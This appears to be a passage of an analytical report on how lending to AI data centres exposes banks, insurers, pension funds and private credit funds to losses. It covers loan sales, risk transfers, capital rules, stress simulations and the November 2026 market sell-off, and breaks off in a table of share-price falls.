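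Other lenders began to sell in November. ING, a Dutch bank, invited bids for more than a dozen data-centre loans worth about $500 million, including a $25 million piece of the New Mexico loan. Few such auctions had consisted only of data-centre debt, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网. ING's auction came days after elections in which the Democrats did well, and the governor-elect of Texas had called for an immediate halt to data-centre construction. Société Générale was selling too, and the two banks together were offering up to $800 million, according to 星島日報, a Chinese-language newspaper.

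Teixeira Alves (2026), in *Bancos começam a vender créditos ligados a centros de dados de IA*, reported on December 1 that HSBC sold its $300 million of Stargate loans at about 85% of face value. The loss of roughly $45 million is trivial for HSBC, but the price matters more for banks with billions of dollars of similar loans, because their auditors and supervisors can now use it as a benchmark.

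### Limits on lending to one borrower

The Basel Committee's international standard on large exposures limits a bank's exposure to one borrower, or to a group of connected borrowers, to 25% of its Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money. A bank with $200 billion of Tier 1 capital could have up to $50 billion at risk with one group.

Borrowers can be connected even if they have different owners. The standard gives the example of a landlord and a tenant who pays a significant part of the rent. A bank that lends to several data-centre vehicles with Oracle as their main tenant may therefore have to add those loans together, along with anything it has lent to Oracle itself.

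Banks also set their own limits, normally well below the legal one, and the largest AI loans have started to reach them. The head of technology lending at a big European bank said the bank was close to its lending limit for the sector, according to an article republished by 金融界. Selling loans or transferring their risk could take five months, and the bank could not reuse the capital until then.

These limits make it less likely that one failure will bring down a bank. But many banks have lent to the same few companies, so they reach their limits at around the same time. A developer that one bank turns away may then find the others at their limits too, even if none of them thinks its project is bad.

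### Paying others to take the losses

A bank that can't sell a loan, or wants to keep the customer, can use a synthetic risk transfer, in which it pays investors to absorb part of any losses. Suppose a bank has a $1 billion pool of loans, and investors agree to bear the first $80 million of losses in return for a regular fee. If the pool loses $100 million, the investors cover $80 million and the bank covers the remaining $20 million.

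The deal appeals to the bank mainly because it reduces the capital the bank needs. Regulators set capital requirements as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. In an example from *The rise and risks of synthetic risk transfers* (2026), an article in the BIS Quarterly Review, a deal with a slightly different structure cuts a pool's risk-weighted assets from €650 million to €263 million. A bank that holds capital equal to 14% of that total would need €37 million instead of €91 million, and could use the other €54 million to support new loans.

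Investors usually put up cash or safe securities at the start, so the bank doesn't have to trust them to pay later. This makes the protection much sounder than the promises that got American International Group into trouble in 2008. The weak point is when the protection expires, typically after three to five years. Banks generally match its length to the loans it covers, but a bank that wants to keep lending has to buy more. The BIS article warns that protection may be "expensive or unavailable precisely when capital needs are greatest". The bank would then have to lend less or let its capital ratio fall.

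According to the article, the risk is modest for now. At the end of 2024, these deals covered about 2% or less of bank loans in the EU, the United States, Britain and Canada. They raised the average issuing bank's capital ratio by about 0.43 percentage points, compared with normal ratios of 14% to 16%. For a few banks, they added more than one percentage point. Banks could still buy protection during recent market turbulence, but the loans it covered had performed well, so investors had little reason to withdraw.

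The market has kept growing. European banks' use of risk transfers for corporate loans reached new highs in 2026, led by Barclays and Société Générale (Buttle, 2026, *Barclays, SocGen lead European banks to new corporate SRT highs*). In a box in its November 2026 stability review (Storz, 2026, *Bank reliance on credit protection providers via synthetic risk transfers*), the European Central Bank warned that euro area banks increasingly depend on non-bank investors, who now protect about €630 billion of loans (Jakubowski, 2026, *ECB warns of growing risks from €630bn synthetic credit transfer market*). The BIS article counted almost €800 billion worldwide at the end of 2024, about half of it at EU banks, so the new figure suggests rapid growth, unless the two counts define the market differently.

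Protection for AI loans was already hard to find in the autumn of 2026, before any large default. 金融界 cites a survey by the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson in which some insurers that normally take on part of this risk said they were at or near their limits for data centres. The size of the loans is another obstacle, because investors who want to spread their risk across many borrowers have little reason to accept one that takes up much of a pool. An equal share of the New Mexico loan would be about $900 million, roughly two-fifths of a typical €2 billion pool.

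Some of the transferred risk can also return to banks. Suppose a fund buys the $80 million of risk in the first example with $40 million of its own money and $40 million borrowed from another bank. If the pool loses $60 million, only $20 million of the fund's investment is left. The fund loses its $40 million, and the second bank loses $20 million unless the fund can repay it from other assets. *Synthetic risk transfers*, by the BIS's Basel Committee, lists bank funding of protection sellers as a risk.

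Banks may also free up more capital than the risk they transfer justifies. Osberghaus and Schepens (2026), in *Synthetic, but how much risk transfer?*, studied individual euro area deals and found that banks tend to transfer loans whose capital requirements are high relative to their risk. To check that the requirements caused this, they used a regulation that abruptly raised some loans' risk weights without making the loans riskier. If banks use the freed capital to back loans whose requirements are low relative to their risk, the system can end up with more risk for each dollar of capital, even though every deal follows the rules.

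### An expected loss and what it leaves out

The standard way to estimate a bank's loss on a group of loans is to multiply the probability of default by the share of the money lost when a borrower defaults and by the amount lent. Suppose a bank has lent $60 billion to AI projects, 10% of it defaults, and the bank loses 40% of the defaulted amount. The expected loss is $60 billion × 10% × 40%, or $2.4 billion. If the bank has $200 billion of capital, that is 1.2% of its capital.

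The bank should be able to cover such a loss from its interest income. If the loans pay 2.25 percentage points over the benchmark rate, as CoreWeave's investment-grade loan does, the bank collects $1.35 billion a year above the benchmark, enough to cover the expected loss in less than two years, before the bank's own costs.

But the expected loss is an average, so it doesn't show how much the bank could lose in a bad outcome. If the $60 billion consists of 60 loans of $1 billion each that default independently, there is about a 97% chance that no more than ten will default, which would cost the bank at most $4 billion. If all 60 loans instead depend on the same customer, who has a 10% chance of failing, the expected loss is still $2.4 billion, but the bank will lose either nothing or $24 billion, which is 12% of its capital.

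Real AI loans fall between these extremes, and the Stargate loans are closer to the second. The sites in Texas, Wisconsin and New Mexico all depend heavily on Oracle, and through it on OpenAI. In an internal presentation from July 2026, described by 高, OpenAI projected that it would spend $278 billion more cash than it generated between 2026 and 2030, even as its revenue grew almost tenfold. OpenAI will have to raise most of that from investors, and if they lost confidence, all three sites would suffer at once.

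The simple sum also treats the amount lent as fixed. In the table below, the bank has promised another $20 billion in credit lines. In a slump, borrowers draw all of it, more of them default, and the bank recovers less because many data centres are for sale at once.

| Scenario | Amount lent | Default rate | Share lost | Loss | Share of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | $60 billion | 10% | 40% | $2.4 billion | 1.2% |
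| Credit lines drawn | $80 billion | 10% | 40% | $3.2 billion | 1.6% |
| More defaults as well | $80 billion | 30% | 40% | $9.6 billion | 4.8% |
| Lower recoveries as well | $80 billion | 30% | 60% | $14.4 billion | 7.2% |

The loss in the last row is six times the simple estimate, but the bank would probably survive it. If its $200 billion of capital was 14% of its risk-weighted assets, the loss would reduce that ratio to about 13%.

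The market price of at least one loan has suggested a default risk approaching 30%. If a lender would lose 40% in a default, a price of 90 cents on the dollar implies a default probability of up to 25%. The true probability was probably lower, because buyers also want a discount for a loan that may be hard to sell.

### Small direct exposures and strong indirect links

The ECB concluded in November that euro area banks were not materially exposed to a fall in AI-related assets, but could face spillovers through their strong links with non-banks. The first conclusion fits the other evidence. Even the New Mexico loan, the clearest failure so far, implied losses of around $100 million for an average lender. The European Banking Authority also found banks resilient, with strong capital and profits (*EU/EEA banks continue to display resilience amid sovereign debt pressures*, 2026). An ECB simulation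 of a severe private credit shock found "limited" direct losses, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*.

However, an assessment of all euro area banks together can miss trouble at one of them. The bank that had nearly reached its limit for the technology sector clearly considers its exposure significant. An average also hides the difference between the few banks that arrange the largest loans and the many that make none.

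The indirect links look stronger in the United States. Unlike European banks, American banks are net lenders to funds and other non-bank firms, and they provide large credit lines that these firms rely on for cash, according to the ESRB's *Financial stability risks from linkages between banks and the non-bank financial intermediation* (2026). In a slump, a bank could be unable to sell a construction loan or renew a risk transfer at the same time as a fund draws on its credit line. The bank could manage any one of these problems, but together they would tie up capital that it could otherwise lend to companies unconnected with AI.

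### Britain's capital review

The Bank of England announced in November 2026 that it had completed a review of how much capital banks need, which it said "will support sustainable growth". In that review, the Bank has moved towards lower requirements. In December 2025 its Financial Policy Committee cut its benchmark for Tier 1 capital across the banking system from 14% of risk-weighted assets to 13%. The committee reasoned that banks' assets had become less risky on average, that some banks had become less important to the system, and that new international rules would measure risk more accurately. It also wanted banks to feel freer to use their capital to lend to households and businesses.

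The timing can be questioned. The November report that welcomed the completed review also warned that several vulnerabilities were becoming more likely to cause trouble at once, partly because of AI financing. Risk weights rely heavily on past loan performance, and loans to AI data centres have very little history. Banks might also pay the extra capital out to shareholders instead of lending it.

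For the bank in the table, one percentage point of risk-weighted assets is about $14 billion, nearly the same as the loss in the worst row. If the bank paid that money out and the slump then came, its capital ratio would fall from 14% to about 12%. If it kept the money, the lower requirement would help, because the bank could absorb the loss and go on lending with more room above the minimum than under the old rules.

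## Insurers, pension funds and private credit funds

Much of the money that buys AI loans from banks comes from people saving for retirement. Insurers and pension funds accounted for 70% of the money committed to private credit funds worldwide between January 2017 and May 2026, according to *Stress in global private credit markets* (Cera, Dieckelmann and colleagues, 2026), an article in the European Central Bank's stability review. Insurers and pension funds also lend directly and buy bonds.

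### Why a life insurer wants a 20-year loan

A life insurer takes money now and promises to pay it back over many years. If it invests in five-year bonds to meet a 20-year promise, it has to reinvest three times at whatever interest rate it can get. A 20-year bond removes most of that risk. Private loans also pay extra because they are hard to sell, and an insurer that never expects to sell gives up little by holding them. IAIS's *GIMAR 2025 Section 3.2* (2025), from the international association of insurance supervisors, lists both reasons for such investments, along with diversification.

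Suppose an insurer guarantees its customers 5% a year. If it buys Hyperion's bonds at a yield of 6.58%, it keeps $1,580 a year on every $100,000, before costs. Meta's own bonds would have yielded at least a percentage point less, leaving the insurer at most $580. An insurer that earns more can offer customers a better rate and attract more savings, which it must then invest. Rosanes (2026), in *US annuity boom fuels private credit surge that worries regulators*, links insurers' growing appetite for private credit to strong sales of annuities, contracts that turn savings into a guaranteed return or income.

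Some insurers are owned by asset managers that find loans for them to buy. Apollo owns the life insurer Athene, and KKR owns Global Atlantic. Apollo arranges loans to companies and infrastructure projects, and Athene, which sells annuities, buys some of those loans. Milliman, an actuarial consultancy, suggests that companies building infrastructure may now turn to such managers for loans instead of going to regional banks. It says Apollo put about $38 billion into "next-generation infrastructure, digital platforms, and compute capacity" between 2022 and 2025.

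A manager that earns fees on every loan has a reason to make too many. Apollo's shareholders also own Athene, so they would lose money if the loans went bad, but only up to the value of their stake. Any further losses would fall on policyholders and whoever protects them.

In its March 2026 note on hyperscalers' borrowing, the BIS says that off-balance-sheet vehicles strengthen the links between hyperscalers and these investors. It names three ways financial stress could spread through those links: a vehicle may struggle to refinance its debt, private lenders may pull back in bad times, and a slump may trigger the hyperscalers' guarantees. Refinancing should matter little at Hyperion, which repays its bonds gradually. A pullback by private lenders threatens new projects more than existing ones.

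### Ratings, feeders and reinsurers

Regulators require insurers to hold more capital against riskier investments, and they judge risk mostly by credit ratings. Many data-centre loans have private ratings, which the agency gives to the borrower and its investors but does not publish. If a $1 billion loan required $10 million of capital with a strong rating and $50 million with a junk rating, the insurer and the borrower would both prefer an agency that rates generously.

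The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) coordinates insurance regulation across the US states. It is reviewing the ratings on insurers' data-centre debt, including debt for unfinished projects, according to *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* (Lucas, 2026). The review covers the tenants' finances, the clauses that let them leave, and the builders' record of delays and cost overruns. Since January 2026 the NAIC has been able to override a rating that differs from its own analysis by more than three notches. That margin is wide enough that if an agency rates a loan A- and the NAIC thinks it deserves BBB-, the lowest investment grade rating, the A- stands because the gap is exactly three notches.

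US insurers' annual filings list the value of each privately rated bond, according to S&P Global, but they don't show how much an insurer relies on each rating agency. Apollo has published a breakdown for Athene, but other insurers don't have to publish one.

Insurers can also lower their capital requirement by changing the form of an investment. They normally have to hold a lot of capital against a share in a private credit fund. With a "rated note feeder", a separate vehicle buys the share and pays for it mostly by selling rated notes to the insurer. The insurer can treat the notes as bonds and hold less capital, although the underlying loans are the same. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Life insurers’ fastest-growing private credit vehicle draws NAIC scrutiny* that Moody's has warned that the credit risk in these structures is untested.

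Offshore reinsurance can reduce the capital that an insurance group as a whole must hold. A US insurer pays a reinsurer, often a sister company in a place like Bermuda, to take over some of its promises to customers. The investments backing those promises may move too. If US rules would require $8 of capital for every $100 of promises and the reinsurer's local rules require $5, the group frees $3 without changing its loans or what it owes customers. The US requirement may have been too high, but outsiders often can't tell, because many offshore and captive reinsurers (those that serve only their own group) don't have to disclose their finances, according to National Mortgage News' *Is private credit a $2 trillion-dollar insurance timebomb?*. The NAIC's newest checks on private credit cover ratings, valuations and offshore reinsurance, as Rodriguez (2026) describes in *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion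 in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*.

### How much they hold

Cera and colleagues estimate that euro area insurers have about €211 billion in private credit, or 2.3% of their assets, and pension funds about €52 billion, or 1.4%. These figures cover all private credit, and most of the money went to companies unrelated to data centres.

No one has published the AI share. If it matched the roughly 8% that Aldasoro and colleagues found at private credit funds, the exposure of insurers and pension funds together would be about €21 billion, less than 0.2% of their assets. This figure excludes their hyperscaler bonds and technology shares. It also excludes bonds secured on a pool of data centres, because the ECB's estimate leaves out collateralised securities.

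Estimates of insurers' exposure to private credit depend heavily on how it is defined. S&P Global's *Insurance Brief* puts private credit at €515 billion, or 5.1% of investments, for insurers and reinsurers across the EU. Cera and colleagues started from the same 5.1% and got to 2.3%, largely by removing mortgages and countries outside the euro area.

American insurers hold much more by any broad measure. Moody's counted $807 billion of highly illiquid debt at US life insurers at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *US Life Insurers Held $807 Billion of Highly Illiquid Credit* (2026). That was 20% of their bonds and loans, up from 18% a year earlier. The count includes debt with a private rating, no outside rating, or no observable market price. CreditSights, a research firm quoted by National Mortgage News, uses a wider definition and puts the total at nearly a third of the industry's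 $5.6 trillion in assets.

The holdings are also concentrated. Private Equity Wire, citing the same Moody's research, reports that about ten insurers own $352 billion of private and illiquid investments, nearly 10% of which is below investment grade. In Europe, too, a few large institutions hold much of the total. One insurer could therefore hold 10% even though the average is 2.3%.

An insurer that guarantees AI debt without buying it would not appear in any of these counts. Duarte and Shaw (2026) report in *Barclays Turns to Insurers to Hedge Billions of Data Center Debt* that Barclays was looking for default protection on more than $10 billion of AI infrastructure debt in October 2026. If insurers agree to provide it, they will bear losses on loans that still appear in Barclays' accounts.

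### Loans to companies that AI may hurt

Private lenders are also linked to AI through their loans to software companies. They used to favour these companies because customers paid subscriptions year after year and the businesses needed little equipment. AI can now do the work of some of their products and makes competing products cheaper to write.

Business development companies (BDCs) are American funds that lend mostly to small and mid-sized firms and must report every loan to the securities regulator. By the end of 2025, they had lent about $115 billion to software firms, a fifth of all their lending, according to *AI disruption in private credit*, a BIS bulletin published in July (Avalos, Cornelli and Eren, 2026). *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (BIS, 2026) estimates that loans to firms that sell software by subscription exceeded $500 billion across private credit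 as a whole. That is more than twice what private credit funds had lent to AI companies.

The software loans were performing well, with borrowers behind on less than 1% of them, a lower share than for BDCs' other loans. But many loans let a borrower add interest to its debt instead of paying it in cash, which can hide trouble for a while. Lenders weren't charging software firms any more than other borrowers. Avalos and colleagues suggest this may be because BDCs picked software firms that were as safe as their other borrowers, or because competition made the lenders careless.

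Investors in BDCs may have begun to worry before the lenders did. The March BIS article found that shares of BDCs with many software loans had underperformed those with few by about five percentage points since October 2025. The July bulletin found no discount for software, but it compared share prices with dividends, and its data ended in late 2025, before much of the fall in software shares.

If the loans go bad, many funds will take losses at the same time because they lend to the same firms. About 60% of software lending by business development companies (BDCs) goes to firms that borrow from at least seven BDCs, up from under 10% in 2015. The five largest BDCs hold around 37% of the loans.

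### Offsetting losses, or both at once

Software loans and data-centre loans appear to hedge each other. Data centres should be full if AI takes over the work of business software, and software firms keep their customers if AI disappoints.

This works less well for lenders than for shareholders, because the interest on the healthy loans doesn't rise to cover losses on the others. For example, a fund might hold $50 of each kind of loan, and either kind might lose 20% when things go badly for it.

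| What happens to AI | Loss on software loans | Loss on data-centre loans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It grows, and software firms adapt | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| It replaces much software, at a good profit | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| It disappoints | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| It replaces much software, but earns little | $10 | $10 | $20 |

A fund with $100 of software loans would lose $20 in the second row and nothing in the third. The mixed fund loses $10 in both, so it has traded a chance of a large loss for a greater chance of a medium one. The trade is still worthwhile, especially for a fund that has borrowed.

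The last row is the dangerous case, and it is plausible. Competition could make AI cheap enough to ruin software firms while leaving it earning too little to pay for the data centres. More efficient models could have the same effect by needing fewer chips. A recession could hurt both groups of borrowers even if AI didn't cause it.

Withdrawals by the funds' investors could also link the two risks. If losses on software loans lead investors to take money out, a fund has less to lend to data-centre developers, even those with sound projects.

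### Who can ask for their money back

Most private credit funds are closed, so investors commit money for years and can't withdraw it before the fund winds up. Listed BDCs also keep their money, because an investor who wants to leave must sell the shares to somebody else. The share price may fall, but the fund doesn't have to sell any loans.

Non-traded BDCs, by contrast, have sold shares to many individual investors, who can ask the fund to buy them back, usually every quarter. The fund typically limits withdrawals to 5% of its assets per quarter.

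Investors ran into those limits in 2026. At ten non-traded BDCs that the rating agency Fitch follows, redemption requests averaged 9.7% of shares in the first quarter and 10.3% in the second, according to Chronograph's *Exploring AI’s Implications for Software Exposures in Direct Lending* (2026). Most funds held redemptions to 5%, so an investor in a typical fund got back about half of what they asked for. An investor who expects this and needs $50,000 has good reason to request $100,000, so the requests probably overstate how much money investors wanted to withdraw.

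The limit slows withdrawals but doesn't stop them. A fund that pays out 5% every quarter shrinks by about 19% in a year, and research cited by Avalos and colleagues finds that cash and loan repayments usually can't cover withdrawals at that pace. The fund then has to borrow from banks or sell loans. Managers may also pay more than 5% to protect their reputation. One large non-traded BDC exceeded its limit in early 2026, for the first time.

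But non-traded BDCs hold only about a quarter of BDCs' software loans, or roughly $29 billion. A run on them would hurt their investors and cause some difficulty for their banks, but most private credit is held in funds that aren't exposed to runs.

### Is patient money safer?

Torsten Slok of Apollo, which earns fees from this kind of lending, made the fullest case for these lenders to central bankers in June. In *AI and Financial Stability* (Slok, 2026), he argues that a data centre with a 20-year life should be financed by pension funds, whose obligations stretch as far ahead, rather than by bank deposits, which customers can withdraw overnight. He cites research in which insurers steadied bond prices during downturns, and expects any AI slump to be slower and more orderly as a result.

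The argument that long-term investors can absorb losses without facing a run is strongest for pension funds. Workers generally can't demand their pensions early if they become worried about data centre debt, so a fund can wait for a loan to recover or take the loss over many years.

Life insurers' funding is less long-term than it looks. Many popular annuities guarantee a rate for only three to ten years, and customers can often withdraw earlier if they pay a penalty. Insurers had also promised private credit funds another $90 billion that the funds had not yet requested, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Insurers Have Promised Private Credit Funds $90B* (2026), and might have to sell stocks or bonds to pay it in a downturn. The sum is under 1% of their assets, so paying it would be inconvenient for most insurers and a serious problem for only a few.

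Insurers are also more leveraged than American private credit funds, for which Cera and colleagues cite average leverage of about 30%. An insurer with $100 of assets might have only $8 of its owners' money, with most of the rest owed to policyholders. If it had put 10% of its assets into data-centre loans and lost 40% of that, half its capital would be gone. US insurers also borrow from the Federal Home Loan Banks, a group of government-sponsored lenders. Policyholders can't make margin calls, but a regulator can require an insurer to raise capital, and the insurer can reduce the amount it needs by selling its riskiest bonds.

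*Assessing Life Insurers' Interconnectedness Through Corporate Credit Investments* (Meisenzahl, Polacek and Overpeck, 2026) cites research showing that insurers with similar portfolios tended to sell the same corporate bonds in 2008, which pushed prices down further. This is compatible with Slok's evidence that insurers are steady holders, because they may keep bonds when prices fall but sell when a downgrade raises their capital requirement. Investors who all own bonds that depend on Meta or Oracle would face the same downgrade on the same day.

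Slok also argues that a data-centre loan with a hyperscaler's guarantee carries the same risk as the hyperscaler's own bonds, with a building as extra security. But Hyperion's bonds received a lower rating than the hyperscaler's own, and investors demanded a higher yield to hold them.

The best evidence that private credit hasn't weakened insurers comes from *Private Credit and Life-Insurer Solvency* (Powell and Morris, 2026), a paper for a law and economics think tank. It uses annual filings to test whether insurers with more private credit were in worse financial shape. ICLE's *TLDR Private Credit What the Data Actually Show* (2026) reports that the paper found no statistically significant relationship after allowing for lasting differences between companies. This is reassuring, but the data don't include a slump in AI data centres, because there hasn't been one. If private ratings are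 too generous, they could also make an insurer's capital look stronger than it is.

When an American life insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders, up to each state's limit. Dayen (2026), in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, sees this as a bailout arranged in advance. But the money comes mainly from charges on the surviving insurers, many of which could own the same loans.

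## How a shock would spread, and what simulations and the 2026 sell-offs show

Banks, insurers and funds own claims on the same few AI companies and lend to one another, so they would probably take losses at the same time. One large customer's decision to build less could hurt all of them, even if nobody missed a payment.

### From one spending cut to a weaker economy

Suppose a hyperscaler that planned to spend $200 billion next year announces that it will spend $150 billion. It might do so because AI earns too little. The research firm Gartner projects that AI revenue through 2030 will fall $4.9 trillion short of what data-centre owners need to cover their costs and make a decent return, according to Schmedders. The shock could then spread in this order:

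1. The hyperscaler cuts its plans but keeps paying its rent and its bondholders. This needs no default.
2. Investors mark down chipmakers' shares, neoclouds' bonds and the debt of half-built data centres, all on the same day. This needs no default either.
3. Weak borrowers can't refinance. A neocloud with loans due next year has fewer orders to show lenders, who ask for more interest than it can pay. Defaults become likely here, though a company with enough cash may only have to stop building.
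4. Leveraged holders of AI shares and debt sell assets to repay their own lenders. A fall in prices is enough to cause this without a default.
5. Banks and funds that have lost money, or expect to, lend less to everyone, including companies unconnected with AI. Fear of defaults can be enough.
6. Companies cancel projects, and households whose shares have fallen spend less. No default is necessary, and the weaker economy may lead the hyperscaler to cut again.

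The hyperscaler's own bonds may not fall when it cuts spending. A company that spends $50 billion less has $50 billion more cash and fewer bonds to sell. Duquerroy and colleagues found that hyperscalers' spreads widened when they announced more spending, so a cut might narrow them. The bonds would probably fall only if investors took the cut as a sign that earlier investments were failing.

Suppliers would lose either way, because the $50 billion would have been their revenue. BIS's *Annual Economic Report* (2026) singles out data-centre engineering and construction contractors, whose balance sheets are comparatively weak.

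### The arithmetic of a forced sale

Suppose a fund owns $100 of assets, bought with $20 of its own money and $80 of borrowed money. Its lenders won't let its assets exceed five times its own money. The assets then lose 4% of their value.

| | Assets | Debt | Own money | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100 | $80 | $20 | 5 times |
| After a 4% loss | $96 | $80 | $16 | 6 times |
| After selling $16 of assets | $80 | $64 | $16 | 5 times |
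| After a further 2% loss | $78.40 | $64 | $14.40 | 5.4 times |
| After selling $6.40 of assets | $72 | $57.60 | $14.40 | 5 times |

A loss of $4 forces the fund to sell $16 of assets. If many funds do the same and prices fall another 2%, it has to sell $6.40 more. The second round of sales is smaller than the first as long as the first pushes prices down by less than 5%. A fall that small seems likely for the bonds of a large company with many potential buyers, but less likely for loans to a half-built data centre, which may attract only a few bidders.

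In general, a fund with leverage of L that loses a fraction x of its assets must sell (L − 1) × x of its original assets. A pension fund with no debt does not have to sell anything. American private credit funds, with average leverage of about 30%, would need to sell less than $2 of every $100 in assets after a 4% loss.

Lenders could also let the fund in the table run at six times leverage, so that it could wait for prices to recover. They are less likely to allow that if they fear losses themselves.

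A fund that must raise cash quickly will often sell whatever has a ready buyer. If nobody wants its data-centre loans, it may sell government bonds or shares in other industries, which spreads the losses to markets unconnected with AI. Some hedge funds buy government bonds with large amounts of short-term borrowing, and The Next Web quotes a BIS warning that this creates a risk of fire sales. If AI losses pushed down government bond prices, these hedge funds could be forced to sell too.

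Tobias Adrian, who heads the IMF's monetary and capital markets department, told a central banking forum in Portugal that his biggest worry was that "there's leverage by the borrowers and there's leverage by the investors", according to ChannelNews' *AI boom sparks warning from top economists as financial risks mount*. The borrowers' leverage is fairly easy to find in company accounts. Outsiders know much less about the investors' leverage, which determines how much investors would have to sell in a shock.

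### Promises that turn into debt

Losses could also emerge slowly, through company accounts. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, describes a November analysis in which six ECB economists compared AI financing with the period before 2008. They found five resemblances:

- Companies have made promises that work like debt but don't appear as debt in their accounts.
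- Some suppliers finance their own customers, which inflates expected revenue.
- Bond investors may not believe the credit ratings.
- Some loans last longer than the assets or contracts behind them.
- Leverage is building up outside the banks.

The economists put the off-balance-sheet commitments of eight companies, including Nvidia, Broadcom and Anthropic, at more than $4 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. The Bank of England's estimate of potential hyperscaler exposure is also just over $4 trillion, but it covers different companies and includes their ordinary debt.

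If AI earnings disappoint, the ECB's economists expect these commitments to move gradually onto balance sheets. At Hyperion, for example, Meta would have to record a liability for its guarantee once it thought it would probably have to pay. Its recorded debt would rise just as its profits were falling, and its credit rating might suffer.

Lichtenberg compares this with Citigroup, which took $49 billion of assets from its off-balance-sheet vehicles onto its own books in December 2007. But Citigroup was a highly leveraged bank that depended on short-term funding. A hyperscaler with large profits and bonds that mature decades from now could carry the extra debt much more easily. The main damage would probably be a lower credit rating, which could still make insurers sell.

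Hyperscalers' profits may also be less steady than they look. Part of what Alphabet and Amazon report as "other income" comes from increases in the value of their stakes in Anthropic. If investors valued AI labs less, both companies would report lower profits, although their cash would not fall.

### What the ECB simulated

The most detailed official simulation is the one the ECB published in May 2026. It estimates what euro area banks, insurers and pension funds would lose in a severe private credit shock. The losses come in three stages:

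| Stage | What happens | Assumed losses |
|---|---|---|
| Private credit | Borrowers default, especially software firms | 10% of loans default and lenders lose half of that money; for software, 30% default and lenders lose 80% |
| Related debt | Software firms also default on junk bonds and on loans that banks arranged for other investors | 30% default, and lenders lose 80% |
| Market reaction | Investors withdraw from risky funds and sell shares | Shares fall 30%, and high-yield bonds lose 25% |

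Lenders therefore lose 5% of their ordinary private credit and 24% of their software loans. These are severe assumptions, since BDCs' software borrowers were behind on less than 1% of their loans.

Banks lose at most 1.3% of their equity, even after all three stages, because they have lent fairly little to private credit funds and the funds' own investors take losses first. The 12 banks in the ECB's data had €62.5 billion of private credit exposure, or 2.5% of their equity, so a total loss on it would not cause them to fail. But that figure covers only money already lent, and borrowers might draw on their unused credit lines in a slump.

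In the exercise, pension funds lose 5% to 6% of their assets and insurers lose around 4%, according to the Asia Business Daily news report *ECB*. Very little of this loss comes from private credit itself. Insurers hold about 2.3% of their assets in private credit, so they would lose only about 0.6% of their assets even if every loan did as badly as the software loans.

By far the largest losses come from the market reaction. A pension fund with 15% of its assets in shares would lose 4.5% of its assets from the 30% fall in share prices alone. The insurer in an earlier example had $8 of its owners' money for every $100 of assets, so a 4% loss would wipe out half its capital if it bore the loss in full. But customers bear part of the loss, because many policies pay out according to how the investments perform. The ECB thinks insurers and pension funds can generally cope because their funding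 is long-term.

The simulation hits software firms hardest, and they suffer if AI succeeds at replacing their products. It has no separate shock for data centres, so it does not test an AI slump. It also assumes that investment-grade bond prices stay the same, although hyperscalers do most of their borrowing in that market. If an insurer had 20% of its assets in ten-year investment-grade bonds and their yields rose by one percentage point, it would lose another 1.4% of its assets. Government bond yields might fall in a slump, which would offset some of this loss.

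AI alone might not cause a 30% fall in global share prices. *AI and the global economy*, a BIS bulletin (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), reports that AI firms made up 40% of the US stock market's value in 2025. US shares make up about 64% of a leading global index, so American AI firms are roughly a quarter of it. If they lost half their value and nothing else moved, the index would fall about 13%. For it to fall 30%, shares in many other companies would also have to fall sharply.

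The ECB also compared private credit with subprime mortgages. It put the American private credit market at $1.4 trillion, or 4.7% of GDP, at the end of 2024, compared with $1.5 trillion, or 10.9% of GDP, for subprime loans in 2006. Private credit has less leverage and more long-term funding than subprime did. The ECB therefore thought private credit alone was unlikely to threaten euro area stability, but warned that lending to AI data centres could make exposures grow quickly.

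### Warnings from the BIS and the IMF

The BIS notes that large falls in share prices and corporate credit rarely happen together, and gives 2008 and March 2020 as exceptions. It warns that an AI bust or a rise in interest rates could do comparable damage if investors reassessed risk so sharply that companies could no longer borrow. The Next Web reported this warning less cautiously in June 2026, saying that an AI bust could hit credit markets as hard as the 2008 crisis.

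The BIS describes this as a possibility and gives no probability or loss estimate. March 2020 is also a much milder precedent than 2008, because markets recovered quickly after central banks intervened. BIS researchers had called the risks from AI borrowing "moderate". Both judgments can be right if a severe outcome is possible but not very likely.

The BIS report models AI companies' investment as a contest that only a few firms expect to win. Suppose two companies each spend $60 trying to win a market worth $100. Either might find the gamble worthwhile, but together they spend $120 and lose $20. The report compares a scenario in which AI delivers its full expected revenue with one in which AI is half as productive and some of the financing disappears. As the companies commit more money, the sector's surplus after investment and debt payments shrinks, and can become negative in the bad scenario.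 The model explains why sensible companies might build too much, but it doesn't estimate what their lenders would lose.

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) adds that AI could disappoint investors even if it makes the economy more productive. Competition could hold down prices, so customers get most of the benefit and AI companies earn too little to justify their investment. The IMF warned in April that lower profit expectations could reduce investment and cause markets to fall abruptly. Lenders therefore can't rely on technical progress alone to get their money back.

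### What happened in November

The sell-off in autumn 2026 was a partial test of how a shock would spread. Companies linked to data centres lost $4.2 trillion of market value between June and mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *Data-Center-Linked Stocks Lose $4.2 Trillion in Market Value Since June* (2026). They had gained $9.4 trillion over the previous 12 months, so a shareholder who had held the whole group since mid-2025 was still well ahead, but someone who had bought in June with borrowed money was much worse off.

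The sharpest fall came on November 5, after the Democrats won the midterm elections. Investors feared that opposition to data centres would slow construction. Analysts at UBS estimated that pauses could put at risk about 30% of the US data-centre capacity expected in 2028 (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, 2026). An index of semiconductor shares fell as much as 11.2% during the day. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 4.4%, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq entered a correction, meaning it had fallen at least 10% from its peak (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months as data centre backlash*, 2026).

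Suppliers fell much more than their customers. Dziurko (2026), in *$2.5T has been wiped from US stocks*, a personal newsletter, lists these falls for the day:

| Company | Role in the AI boom | Fall on November 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Hyperscaler | 2.3% |
| Microsoft | Hyperscaler | 3.3% |
| Amazon | Hyperscaler | 3.6% |
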